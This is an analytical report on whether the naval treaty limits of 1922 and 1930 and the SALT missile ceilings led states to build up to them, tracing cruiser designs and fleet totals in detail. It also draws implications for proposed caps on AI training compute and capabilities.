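# Naval and nuclear treaty ceilings as build-up targets, and what they suggest about caps on AI

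## What the naval and nuclear treaties limited

Arms-control treaties mostly work by setting maximums on the size of the weapons each party may build or the number it may own. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did this, as did the nuclear missile agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union reached in the 1970s through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Maximums are meant to restrain states, but in several well-known cases states seem to have treated them as targets, and critics have blamed the treaties for some of the building that followed.

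President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on new missile limits at Vladivostok in November 1974. At a press conference eight days later, on 2 December, a reporter said that American forces had not quite reached the new ceiling and asked whether Ford meant to stay below it or reach it. Ford answered that he would stay below it, since that was the agreement, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling" (White House, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States*, 1974). He added that his next budget would keep the forces at that level or aim to reach it.

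Proposals to limit AI take a similar form. Some would cap the computing used to train a model, some would cap its abilities, and others would ban only superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If ceilings on ships and missiles led states to build up to the limit, or to build more of what the treaties left out, a cap on AI could have the same effect on the companies and governments it covers.

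In this report, a *ceiling* is the highest number, size or performance that a treaty or rule permits. A *unit limit* is a ceiling on each item, such as the weight of one ship, while an *aggregate ceiling* applies to a state's total, such as all its missile launchers. *Slack* is the gap between what a state has and what the ceiling allows. A ceiling counts as a *build-up target* only if it leads a state to build more or larger weapons than it otherwise would have.

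### Warships: Washington 1922 and London 1930

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. Its strictest terms covered capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which navies then measured their strength. Article IV, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also limited each country's total aircraft carrier tonnage and the size of each carrier, normally to 27,000 tons.

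The Article IV totals governed replacement ships and did not quite match the fleets that the powers kept in 1922. After the treaty's prescribed exchanges of old ships for new, the United States would retain 525,850 tons and the British Empire 558,950, both slightly over their totals. Japan's retained ships came to 301,320 tons, 13,680 below its total. Japan could not use that remaining tonnage at once, because the powers abandoned their existing capital-ship programmes and, apart from some named exceptions, agreed to lay down no new capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921.

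The terms for smaller warships were much looser. Article XI limited every warship other than a capital ship or carrier to 10,000 tons, and Article XII limited the guns on any such ship laid down in future to 8 inches. Neither article mentions cruisers, but they were the only ships in this group that came near these limits. The treaty did not limit the number or total tonnage of cruisers a power could build. The American delegation had proposed extending the capital-ship ratios to smaller warships, but the British and the French refused, and the conference abandoned the attempt to set a total.

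The cruiser limit also separated two legal classes of warship. The treaty's closing definitions, reproduced in the online archive ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), class any future warship other than a carrier as a capital ship if it exceeds 10,000 tons or carries a gun above 8 inches. A cruiser even one ton over the limit counted as a capital ship, subject to the ten-year pause and the national total. Through the 1920s, the most powerful surface warship that a signatory could lay down at any time and in any number was therefore one of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns.

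The treaty defined those tons as *standard displacement*, the weight of the completed ship with crew, engines, ammunition, provisions and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve feed water (the spare water for its boilers). A ton was 2,240 pounds. Because fuel did not count, a navy could give a ship a long range while adding only the weight of the structure around the tanks to its treaty tonnage.

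The Washington treaty was to run at least to the end of 1936. On 22 April 1930, the same five powers signed a second treaty in London, and three of them accepted limits on total cruiser tonnage, which the first treaty had lacked. Part III, as reproduced in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* on the naval-history site NavWeaps, binds only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. It separates cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, usually called heavy cruisers, from the rest, called light cruisers. The limits below applied to completed ships on 31 December 1936. The last column is the sum of the two tonnages.

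| | Heavy cruisers (number) | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) | All cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| British Commonwealth | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 | 208,850 |

The American ceiling for heavy cruisers was 180,000 tons, exactly enough for 18 ships of 10,000 tons each, so it was set as if every ship would be built to the individual limit. Article 18 let the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers and build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each one. Had it traded all three, its cruisers would have totaled 338,998 tons, two tons less than the British total. The negotiators had plainly calculated parity on the assumption that each navy would use its whole allowance.

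Article 19 also allows navies to build up to the ceiling. It limits new construction to "the amount necessary to reach the maximum allowed tonnage", plus replacements for ageing ships. A navy below its ceiling could therefore build up to it as an ordinary programme, without acting in bad faith. The article permitted this building but did not require it, and whether the navies would have built as much without that permission is a separate question.

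Two further provisions allowed parties to build beyond the totals. Under Article 21, a party that judged that shipbuilding by a power not bound by the cruiser terms materially affected its security could raise its own tonnage after giving notice, and the other parties could then make proportional increases. The treaty also exempted some vessels, including warships of up to 600 tons and slow, lightly armed ones of up to 2,000 tons.

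### Missiles: SALT I, Vladivostok and SALT II

In the nuclear agreements, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the continental United States and the Soviet Union. An SLBM is a submarine-launched ballistic missile. SALT counted launchers, which are the silos, submarine tubes and other devices that each fire one missile. Satellites can photograph a silo or a submarine, but not a missile stored in a warehouse. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) allow one missile to carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, so a state can multiply its warheads without adding launchers.

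The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, the Interim Agreement of 26 May 1972, barred both sides from starting to build more fixed ICBM launchers. It allowed them to add submarine launchers if they retired older launchers in exchange. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American research organisation, the United States could go from 656 SLBM launchers to 710, on 44 submarines, but only by replacing 54 older ICBM launchers. The Soviet Union could go from 740 SLBM launchers to 950, but for every one above 740 it had to dismantle an older land-based or submarine launcher. Each side could therefore build up to its submarine ceiling, but doing so would not increase its total number of missile launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile.

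At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a successor. The joint statement that the White House (1974) released on 24 November mentioned only "a certain agreed aggregate number" of weapons. The figures appear in a confidential note that Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, gave the Soviet ambassador on 10 December, since published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian as *Aide-Mémoire*. Each side could have up to 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, counting ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers. No more than 1,320 of its ICBMs and SLBMs could carry MIRVs. Each side could choose its own mix within these totals, but the ban on new ICBM launchers continued. The note describes each side as "entitled" to its number, a word that suggests an allowance as much as a restriction.

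SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, turned this outline into a set of ceilings nested inside one another. The document archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has the full text as the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The outermost ceiling was again 2,400, for launchers, heavy bombers and any long-range ballistic missiles carried on aircraft, and it was to fall to 2,250 during 1981. Inside it lay three more:

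- 1,320 for missile launchers with MIRVs, air-launched ballistic missiles with MIRVs, and heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles, taken together;
- 1,200 for the same group without the cruise-missile bombers;
- 820 for launchers of land-based ICBMs with MIRVs.

Secondary accounts are often imprecise about what the limit of 1,320 covered. The Atomic Archive's summary page, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, describes it as a limit on ballistic missiles with MIRVs, which is what it meant at Vladivostok. The 1979 treaty limited those missiles to 1,200, and a state could use the remaining 120 places only for bombers carrying cruise missiles.

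SALT II also had unit limits, which the Vladivostok figures had lacked. Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, carrying at most ten warheads, and an SLBM could carry at most fourteen. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more warheads than its owner had already tested on it. Neither agreement capped the total number of warheads, so the number a state could have depended on how many missiles it fitted with MIRVs and how many warheads each type could carry.

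The United States never ratified the treaty. According to the Atomic Archive, Carter and then Ronald Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The treaty therefore served as a ceiling in practice, though it lacked full legal force.

### Three things that "building up to the ceiling" can mean

The phrase covers different kinds of behaviour, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

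A navy or missile force may design each new weapon to the unit limit. For example, a navy might design a 10,000-ton cruiser because that is the maximum, when 7,000 or 8,000 tons might have been enough. This makes individual weapons larger, and it can happen even if a state builds very few of them.

A state may also raise its total to the limit set by an aggregate ceiling. Ford's "obligation" was of this sort. The relevant comparison is between the state's count or tonnage at a given date and the treaty figure. A ceiling of this kind can also fail to prompt any build-up, because a legislature may decline to pay for the ships, leaving the total below the ceiling for years.

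The remaining possibility is *substitution*, which means moving effort from what a rule limits to what it leaves unlimited. The Vladivostok agreement limited the number of missiles but not their *throw-weight*, the weight of warheads and associated equipment that a missile can deliver. According to the White House transcript, when reporters pressed Ford about larger Soviet missiles, he said that the United States could increase its own throw-weight too, and with it the number of warheads per missile, and he counted this freedom among the agreement's benefits. Substitution can defeat much of a ceiling's purpose without breaching it. SALT II later closed part of this gap by banning any ICBM heavier, or with more throw-weight, than the heaviest already in service.

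### Three explanations for a force that sits at its ceiling

A state that ends up exactly at the permitted number may have built up because of the ceiling. Planners may have adopted the figure as a goal, or a military service may have used it to argue for money, and the state then built weapons it would otherwise have gone without. In this report, a ceiling counts as a build-up target only if it caused building in this way.

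The ceiling may instead have recorded plans that already existed. Negotiators know their own side's programmes and have good reason to ask for a number that accommodates them. On 15 August 1974, three months before Vladivostok, Kissinger told Ford in private that he wanted "a ceiling on strategic forces beyond which we wouldn't go anyway", according to the memorandum of their conversation reproduced on Wikisource. This shows that a ceiling can be redundant by design. But he was describing his aim for the American side before anyone had agreed on 2,400, so the remark cannot settle how that figure worked in practice.

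The ceiling may also have prevented a larger build-up. Ford defended Vladivostok by telling reporters that its limits were well below the forces otherwise expected over the next ten years. He was promoting the agreement, and nobody could check the forecast he was comparing it with. But his argument is a serious one, because force totals alone don't show whether a state with 2,400 launchers would have wanted 3,000 without the ceiling or only 2,000.

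The same ceiling can require cuts from one party to an agreement and give the other a target to build up to. In that press conference Ford described 2,400 both as a cutback for the Soviet Union and as a level that American budgets should aim for. Equal ceilings on unequal forces tend to have this effect, because the smaller force has room to grow and the larger one does not.

Finding ships or missiles at or just below a limit therefore proves little. Telling the explanations apart requires some idea of what the state would have built without a treaty. Evidence for this can come from programmes it drew up before the negotiations, designs its officers preferred, the conduct of states outside the agreement, or what happened once the limit lapsed.

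## How the 10,000-ton limit shaped cruiser designs

A navy that treats a limit on ship size as a target will design each ship to weigh as much as the treaty allows. Cruisers are a good test of this, because the Washington treaty limited their size but not their number, and many of the designers' drawings survive. Cruisers designed to the limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns became known as *treaty cruisers*, and several naval writers between the wars believed the type began with the treaty.

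### Large cruisers before the conference

Before the First World War, the average cruiser displaced under 5,000 tons and carried a few 6-inch guns, according to *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005), a history by the US Navy's ship-design group. Britain departed from this pattern in 1916 with the Hawkins class, ships of 9,750 tons with seven 7.5-inch guns and a speed of 30 knots. The Royal Navy wanted them to hunt German commerce raiders and gave them long-range guns to cripple a raider before it escaped. Other navies noticed that such a ship would also make a formidable raider. HMS Hawkins visited Japan soon after the war and impressed the Japanese navy so much that it adopted the 8-inch gun as its standard cruiser weapon. American planners, who still regarded Britain as a possible enemy, asked for a cruiser with six 8-inch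 guns and a speed of 32.5 knots.

American designers were soon drawing ships of this kind. The Naval Historical Center's *Cruiser Preliminary Design Drawings*, a catalogue of sketches from the navy's Bureau of Construction and Repair, lists three from October 1919, each for a 10,000-ton cruiser with seven or eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 36 knots. Nine more, from January to March 1921, range from 8,250 tons with six 8-inch guns to 12,000 tons with eight. One, dated 7 January 1921, shows a 10,750-ton ship with eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 35 knots. In March 1921, eight months before the Washington conference opened, this design was one of five alternatives that went before the General Board, the committee of senior officers that advised on new ships, according to *Preliminary design for an American 35 knots scout cruiser* (Warshipsresearch, 2025).

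The idea of a 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns therefore predated the treaty. But by 1921 it had led only to the Hawkins class, which had slightly smaller guns, and a set of American sketches. No navy had yet ordered a ship with both features.

### Why 10,000 tons and 8 inches

The limits were just above the Hawkins class's 9,750 tons and 7.5-inch guns. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history website, says the limit came from that class, and Sims and colleagues also note the match. Both accounts were written long after the conference. The Americans also had their own reasons to accept the number. After two years of designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, the US Navy had convinced itself that nothing smaller was worth building for the distances of the Pacific. The limit therefore allowed both the largest cruisers Britain had and the ones the United States wanted.

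French planners may have been moving toward the same size for another reason. In a passage quoted in the online forum thread *AHC/WI*, a French admiral, Grasset, notes that the Versailles treaty limited German ships to 10,000 tons and argues that France should outdo them with ships of 10,000 tons and guns of 7 or 8 inches. A British officer, Dreyer, objected that this would start an upward spiral in cruiser size and leave Britain unable to build enough ships, and he regretted that the Hawkins class had begun it. A forum quotation is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, at least one French officer had treated an earlier treaty's ceiling as a size to match.

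Sims and colleagues conclude that the Washington limit became "both an upper and lower bound" for cruisers. The treaty set the upper bound, and competition created the lower one. A cruiser at the limit could outfight most smaller ones, and a rival could not respond by building a bigger ship, because anything larger counted as a capital ship and fell under the ten-year pause.

### From Sketch A to the Pensacola

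The limit gave the designers of the first American treaty cruisers, the two ships of the Pensacola class, a fixed weight to divide among guns, engines, armour and hull, so any weight added to one had to come from the others.

Design work began in November 1923 with a drawing called Sketch A. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light Cruiser ... "Sketch A" ... November 16, 1923* describes a ship 620 feet long at the waterline, with twelve 8-inch guns in four triple turrets and a speed of 34 knots. The design proved too heavy and too costly, even though its only armour was light plating on the conning tower, the protected post from which officers commanded the ship in battle.

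American designers worked in *normal displacement*, which includes part of a ship's fuel and is therefore higher than the treaty measure. Sketch A came to 11,500 tons on this basis. Fourteen drawings from the first four months of 1925 all come to 11,410 tons, which was evidently the designers' equivalent of 10,000 treaty tons. The main steps in the Naval Historical Center catalogue are these:

| Date | Drawing | 8-inch guns | Speed (knots) | Normal displacement (tons) |
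|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1923 | Sketch A | 12 | 34 | 11,500 |
| January 1925 | Designs 1 to 4 | 12 | 32.5 | 11,410 |
| January 1925 | Designs 7 to 10 | 9 | 32.8 | 11,410 |
| February 1925 | Probably Design 15 | 10 | 34.2 | 11,410 |
| February 1925 | Design 11 | 8 | 32.8 | 11,410 |
| April 1925 | Designs 18-A and 18-B | 10 | 32.5 | 11,410 |

Sketch A was only 90 tons above the later 10,000-ton limit, but its designers had allotted almost no weight to armour. To add real protection within that limit, designers had to reduce the guns or the speed.

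The earliest designs of 1925 kept all twelve guns and saved weight by giving up 1.5 knots. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going about 5 per cent faster, at 34 knots instead of 32.5, takes about 14 per cent more power. The Pensacola, which had engines of 107,000 horsepower, would have needed some 15,000 horsepower more, with heavier boilers and turbines.

Other designs carried fewer guns. The Bureau drew Design 8 to show the General Board what it would take to limit size and cost, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Light Cruiser ... Design # 8* (2008). The design had nine guns in three turrets, on a hull 20 feet shorter than Sketch A's. Removing a turret saves its weight and shortens the part of the ship that needs armour.

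Armour was heavy too. Steel plate one inch thick weighs about 40 pounds per square foot, so adding an inch to a belt (the armour along a ship's waterline) 300 feet long and 15 feet deep on each side of the ship would add about 160 tons. These round dimensions are illustrative, but they show why designers argued over fractions of an inch.

By April 1925 the designers had settled on ten guns and 32.5 knots, the combination used in the Pensacola class. They had given up two guns and 1.5 knots from Sketch A to add some protection, while keeping the design at the maximum weight throughout. The finished ships had an armor belt of 2.5 to 4 inches, which was no thicker than the belts of cruisers with 6-inch guns and could not reliably keep out 8-inch shells.

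The nine sketches of 1921 ranged over almost 4,000 tons and averaged about 10,600, whereas the fourteen drawings of 1925 all have the same displacement. The 1921 figures are probably normal displacements, like those of 1925, since the treaty measure did not yet exist. If so, eight of the nine earlier ships would have fitted under the limit, and the 1925 designs were about 800 tons heavier than the 1921 average, a modest increase of about 8 per cent. The designers of 1925 tried different guns, turrets and speeds but never a lighter ship, which suggests that they treated the limit as a target, although some narrowing happens in any design process as the final choice approaches.

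The finished ships were well under the limit by accident. Sims and colleagues report that the designers had estimated weights so cautiously that USS Salt Lake City, the Pensacola's sister ship, weighed about 900 tons less than planned. The Northampton, the name ship of the next class, was about 600 tons underweight because construction had started before anyone grasped the full size of the error. The missing weight made the ships roll sharply, and in 1931 the Salt Lake City's rolling broke her topmast. Both classes got the nickname "Treaty tinclads" because of their thin protection. The Pensacola's designers had aimed for 10,000 tons, so her completed weight of about 9,100 tons was not a sign of restraint.

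Designers of the Northampton class stopped trying to carry the most guns and put weight into higher sides instead. The ships had nine guns in three turrets rather than ten in four. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *10000 Ton Light Cruiser with Forecastle*, a sketch of September 1925, added a raised foredeck to keep out heavy seas but kept the target weight at 10,000 tons.

### The first ships of the other navies

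Outside observers soon saw that the limit encouraged navies to build up to it. In December 1924 the newspaper report *Naval Armaments* described a design by Sir George Thurston, published in Brassey's naval annual, for a 10,000-ton ship with nine heavy guns. The guns could fire 2,246 pounds of shells in one broadside, compared with about 600 pounds for a wartime light cruiser. The report called this an "evasion" of the treaty, although the treaty allowed a ship of that size and armament.

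The table compares the first cruisers that four of the signatories built after the conference. Weights are in standard displacement.

| | As built (tons) | Compared with the plan or limit | Main guns | Speed (knots) | Side armour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Pensacola class | 9,100 | 900 under the limit | Ten 8-inch | 32.5 | 2.5 to 4 inches |
| Britain, Kent class | 9,750 | 250 under the limit | Eight 8-inch | 31.5 | 1 inch |
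| Japan, Furutaka class | About 9,400 (uncertain) | 2,300 over the planned 7,100 | Six 7.9-inch | 34.5 | 3 inches |
| France, Duguay-Trouin class | 7,250 | 2,750 under the limit | Eight 6.1-inch | 33 | Practically none |

Italy, like France, later favoured what Sims and colleagues call "interceptor" cruisers, which gave up range and other qualities for speed and gun power.

The British faced the same trade-offs as the Americans. The Admiralty wanted 33 knots, and its chief designer intended to leave out the side armour. They compromised on 31.5 knots and a one-inch belt, which would stop splinters but not shells. When critics criticised the protection of two sister ships, Australia and Canberra, an unnamed expert in the 1931 newspaper report *Britain's New Cruisers* answered that "you must sacrifice either speed or armour". The only other way to stay within the limit was to fit fewer or smaller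 guns.

The French ships are a partial exception to the clustering. France authorised them in 1922, after the treaty set its limits, and still chose 6.1-inch guns and a much smaller hull. Because the ships were so far below the limit, their lack of armour was a French preference, not a result of the treaty.

In 1922 the Japanese navy ordered the Furutaka class, with 7.9-inch guns and a 3-inch armour belt on only 7,100 tons. Its designers hoped to manage this by making the armour part of the hull's structure, a technique they had tried on the small cruiser Yubari. The navy wanted the smallest ship that could carry nearly the largest guns the treaty allowed, even though it could have ordered a 10,000-ton ship. This suggests that at first the gun limit influenced its designers more than the weight limit.

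The finished ships were far heavier than planned. Sims and colleagues give the Kako, one of the two ships of the class, a standard displacement of 9,540 tonnes (about 9,400 treaty tons), "barely within Treaty limits". That figure may include some fuel, in which case the true excess was smaller. Japan's next new heavy-cruiser design, the Myoko class, was nominally a 10,000-ton ship. Japan had learned how hard it was to fit 8-inch guns into anything smaller, and by then other navies were building to the limit. Either could have caused the move to 10,000 tons.

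The negotiators of the London treaty evidently set Japan's heavy-cruiser total using the small official figure for these ships rather than their real weight. The total, 108,400 tons, is exactly the weight of eight ships at 10,000 tons and four at 7,100. By then Japan had four ships of roughly this design, the two Furutakas and two more built to much the same plan.

Britain also tried a smaller cruiser, the York class, with 8-inch guns on a planned 8,250 tons, so that the navy could build six for the price of five larger ones. In 1929 the average cost was about £1.8 million for the smaller type and £2.18 million for the larger. The government ordered only two York-class ships before spending cuts and politics ended the plan.

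### Large light cruisers after 1930

After their heavy cruisers were capped in 1930, the three largest navies turned to light cruisers, which could carry guns of up to 6.1 inches. Each ship could still weigh 10,000 tons, but the ceiling on total light-cruiser tonnage gave navies a reason to build smaller ones. The American allowance of 143,500 tons would cover 23 ships of 6,000 tons but only 14 of 10,000.

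Japan moved first, announcing the Mogami class, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and a speed of 37 knots on 8,500 tons. Sims and colleagues describe the problems caused by fitting so much into so little weight. On trials in 1935, firing the guns opened the hull's welded seams, the turrets jammed as the hull flexed, and the ships were dangerously unstable. The navy added bulges to stabilise the hulls, which brought the ships to 11,200 tons, well over the limit, and cut their speed to 35 knots. Designers had also made the turret mountings able to take 8-inch guns, and Japan fitted these before the war, turning the ships from light cruisers into heavy ones.

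The figures announced for the Mogami were false or far too optimistic, but American designers had to respond to them. Their own studies had favoured twelve guns, which gave a better-balanced ship. A twelve-gun cruiser had an "immune zone" of 1,600 yards, a band of ranges in which 8-inch shells would penetrate neither its sides nor its deck. With fifteen guns, the designers could not protect the ship against heavy cruisers at all. After the announcement the navy chose fifteen anyway, for what became the Brooklyn class. As the design grew heavier, the designers left out the forward armour belt to keep the ship under 10,000 tons.

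The General Board considered a smaller successor to the Brooklyn but decided to repeat the design. The total that the United States could build after 1936 was uncertain, and the Board thought the quality of each ship mattered more than the number. Sims and colleagues have little doubt that without the 1930 treaty the navy would have built improved 8-inch cruisers instead. Because the treaty now severely restricted heavy guns, the navy substituted more numerous lighter ones. Navies lost less fighting power through this substitution than it might seem, because a 6-inch gun could fire two or three times as fast as an 8-inch one.

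Britain held out longer. In a speech reported in Time's *The Commons*, the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Bolton Eyres-Monsell, told Parliament that Britain had built small cruisers in the hope that others would follow. When the United States and Japan went on building large ones, he announced that Britain would do the same. The result was the Southampton class, with twelve 6-inch guns on a little over 9,000 tons.

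In 1936 the naval powers still negotiating lowered the maximum size of new cruisers from 10,000 tons to 8,000, but did not limit total tonnage. Britain designed its next large class, the Crown Colony cruisers, to the new limit. The lower limit evidently restrained these ships, since British designs had grown under the old one and the navy had just been building larger cruisers.

Most navies also broke the limit to some degree, mostly without consequence. The treaties provided no inspectors to weigh finished ships. According to Sims and colleagues, no one had thought about what would happen if a ship came out too heavy, and "the answer, it soon developed, was nothing". Britain fitted 4.5-inch armor belts to its Kent-class ships in the 1930s. The naval historian H. Trevor Lenton estimated that this raised HMS Kent's standard displacement to about 10,600 tons, and he doubted that the Admiralty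 ever told the government. Another historian, Leo Marriott, put it at 10,300 tons and believed that the signatories had informally agreed to tolerate 300 extra tons after a refit.

Such cheating strengthens the case that the limit held designers back, because a navy that hides extra weight wants a heavier ship than the treaty permits. The cheating also means official tonnages understate the size of some ships, so the clustering at 10,000 tons partly reflects what navies chose to declare.

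### The charge that the treaty forced the type on navies

Complaints about treaty cruisers began before the first American ones were afloat. In November 1926 Scientific American's *The Treaty Cruiser* asked in its full title whether the type was worth while. The next year the newspaper report *New Cruisers* quoted Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, as saying that the limit had made nearly every British cruiser obsolete "at one stroke" and had "enforced a standard of 10,000 tons". The limit didn't literally enforce that standard, since 10,000 tons was only a maximum. The prospect of rivals building up to it threatened the older cruisers.

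A 1931 essay in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, argued that the First World War had favoured fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns and very large battlecruisers, and had discredited everything in between. The Washington conference then all but abolished the battlecruiser and created the 10,000-ton cruiser, which the essay called "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without". The essay argued that the new ship did no job especially well, since it could not catch a 33-knot light cruiser, survive against battleships, or see further as a scout than a cheaper ship.

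On this account, the costs spread to other types of ship. Aircraft carriers would need 8-inch guns and either great speed or strong protection, destroyers would have to grow, and navies would eventually want a new class of about 16,000 tons to hunt treaty cruisers. The framers had apparently not realised that limiting certain characteristics would force a new type on navies and raise expenditure "all along the line". Americans felt obliged to own treaty cruisers, the author wrote, because other navies had them and they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class".

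That sentence is contemporary evidence, from a writer for a professional naval audience, of a ceiling working as a target. The essay's history is less reliable. It lists Britain's County class, of which the Kents were the first group, among the light cruisers from before the conference, although Britain ordered them in 1924 and their 8-inch guns made them treaty cruisers. It also leaves out the Hawkins class and the American sketches, which show that two navies were interested in large cruisers with heavy guns before any treaty required it. The author conceded that the United States needed cruisers of 9,000 tons or more because it lacked refuelling bases, and that "our own cruiser needs are somewhat different" from those of European navies. The treaty therefore added perhaps a thousand tons to American cruisers that would have been large anyway.

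A calmer article, published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1939) eight years later, argued that the armour of treaty cruisers differed less from that of earlier cruisers than critics claimed, and that progress in protection might have made the newer ships much harder to damage. It also pointed out that warships had been growing for decades without any treaty to encourage it. The first cruiser Detroit carried ten 5-inch guns on 2,089 tons, and her successor of the same name carried ten 6-inch guns on 7,050 tons. The increase from the second Detroit to a 10,000-ton treaty cruiser was smaller, both in tons and in proportion.

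The best-known verdict of Stephen Roskill, a British naval historian sometimes counted among the critics of the treaty cruiser, is on the naval treaties as a whole. In a passage from his book on the battleship Warspite, quoted by the historian Joseph Moretz, he called them the most ineffective of measures and "the most dangerous to those nations which loyally tried to abide" by them. His complaint that the treaties weakened the countries that obeyed them is almost the opposite of the 1931 objection, that the limits led navies to build ships they did not need. Moretz thinks Roskill overstated his case by overlooking how navies adapted, for example by improving their tactical training.

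### What the navies might have built instead

By the late 1920s, Britain, the United States and Japan had clearly converged on heavy cruiser designs of a nominal 10,000 tons, after starting from quite different sizes. The evidence on what their designers would have preferred without a limit varies by navy.

American designers probably wanted ships close to the limit or above it. They had drawn a 12,000-ton cruiser in 1921, and after the limits lapsed the navy built its next heavy cruisers, the Baltimore class, well above 10,000 tons. Sims and colleagues trace those ships back to the Brooklyn class through the Wichita, a single ship built as a version with 8-inch guns, so the treaty still influenced the layout of American cruisers after it stopped limiting their weight. In the American case, the ceiling seems mainly to have reflected what the navy wanted in the early 1920s, and later to have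 kept it from building the larger ships it wanted.

The British case fits the build-up explanation better. In 1927 Britain proposed limiting cruisers to 7,500 tons, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1927). The newspaper report *Smaller Cruisers* stated in 1936 that the Admiralty had "always maintained" that 10,000 tons was excessive. "Always" is an exaggeration, since the Admiralty had built the Hawkins class and ordered the Kents as soon as it could, an eagerness that Sims and colleagues find "somewhat mysterious". Still, Britain twice turned to smaller cruisers, with the York class and again in the early 1930s, but returned to large ones when its rivals would not follow.

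Even for Britain, the comparison depends on what those rivals would have done without a limit. Dreyer had feared an upward spiral in cruiser size, which he traced to the Hawkins class, and it might not have stopped at 10,000 tons. If the United States had built the 12,000-ton cruiser it sketched in February 1921, Britain and Japan would have had to decide whether to build larger ones in response.

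## How many ships were built against the naval totals

The number of cruisers a navy built is a separate matter from their size. Before 1930, the signatories made very different use of their freedom to build cruisers, destroyers and submarines. After that, the three largest fleets can be compared with their allowances under the London totals.

### Cruisers without a total

Japan started building early. *Naval Power*, a May 1924 New Zealand newspaper article archived on Papers Past, put Japanese construction since the Washington conference at 11 light cruisers, 24 destroyers and 22 submarines, totalling 145,406 tons. In the same period Britain had laid down one minelaying cruiser and the United States three submarines.

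The gap in numbers kept growing. *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944* (Walsh, 1944) reprinted a count of the ships each power had laid down and funded between the conference and January 1929: 125 for Japan, 119 for France, 82 for Italy, 74 for Britain and 11 for the United States. Walsh was a senator who had long campaigned for a larger navy, and the count treats a submarine the same as a cruiser. It also leaves out the ships the Americans already had. An official return of December 1932, Hansard's *British and Foreign War Vessels*, lists 251 American destroyers, more than Britain and Japan had combined. Most dated from the First World War, but with so many, the US Navy had little immediate reason to order more.

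Cruisers make a fairer comparison. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) reports that by 1927 the British Empire was building thirteen cruisers with 8-inch guns and Japan had built or planned eight. The United States had laid down only two of the eight that Congress authorised in 1924. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy, puts the modern cruisers in service or under construction in 1927 at 214,000 tons for Japan and 155,000 for the United States.

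The three powers met at Geneva on 20 June 1927 to extend the limits to smaller warships. The Americans proposed a cruiser total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The British wanted tight limits on heavy cruisers and plenty of room for small ones. They said they needed 70 to 75 cruisers to patrol their trade routes, which meant about 600,000 tons. The Americans went up to 400,000 tons. Their navy's General Board considered any ceiling above that figure "practically unlimited". The conference broke up on 4 August without agreement.

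American plans then grew quickly. By February 1929 the United States had 33 cruisers built, building or authorised, 23 of them heavy. Braisted calculates that the completed force would have totalled just over 300,000 tons, about what the Americans had offered to accept at Geneva. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) notes that the American proposal had conveniently matched the number of cruisers the navy meant to buy. The offer therefore seems to have reflected what the navy already planned to build, since Congress authorised roughly the same tonnage with no treaty in force. The failure at Geneva removed the chance of a lower limit on heavy cruisers and may also have helped the programme through Congress.

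Authorising ships was much easier than building them. According to Hansard (1930), the United States still had only ten 8-inch cruisers built or under construction in July 1930, with money to start five more that year.

### The London totals

The 1930 treaty reduced these programmes. Britain dropped three heavy cruisers planned for 1928 and 1929, according to the First Lord of the Admiralty's statement in Papers Past's *The Naval Treaty*. The United States gave up its plan for 23 and would complete no more than 15 before 1936, with an option on three more. Under the treaty text reproduced by NavWeaps, the United States could not complete those three before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. It could therefore have completed at most 16 of its 18 heavy cruisers by 31 December 1936, the date the ceiling applied.

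For light cruisers the treaty may have had the opposite effect. American naval officers wanted 21 heavy cruisers. Braisted writes that the American delegation's plan accepted 18 and in exchange raised the allowance for new light (6-inch) cruisers from 35,000 tons to 70,000. The navy had not asked for the extra light cruisers, and Admiral Hilary Jones, a naval adviser to the delegation, objected that the plan meant more ships and more expense than the General Board's own programme. The final American allowance for all cruisers was 323,500 tons, a little above the roughly 300,000 that Congress had already authorised.

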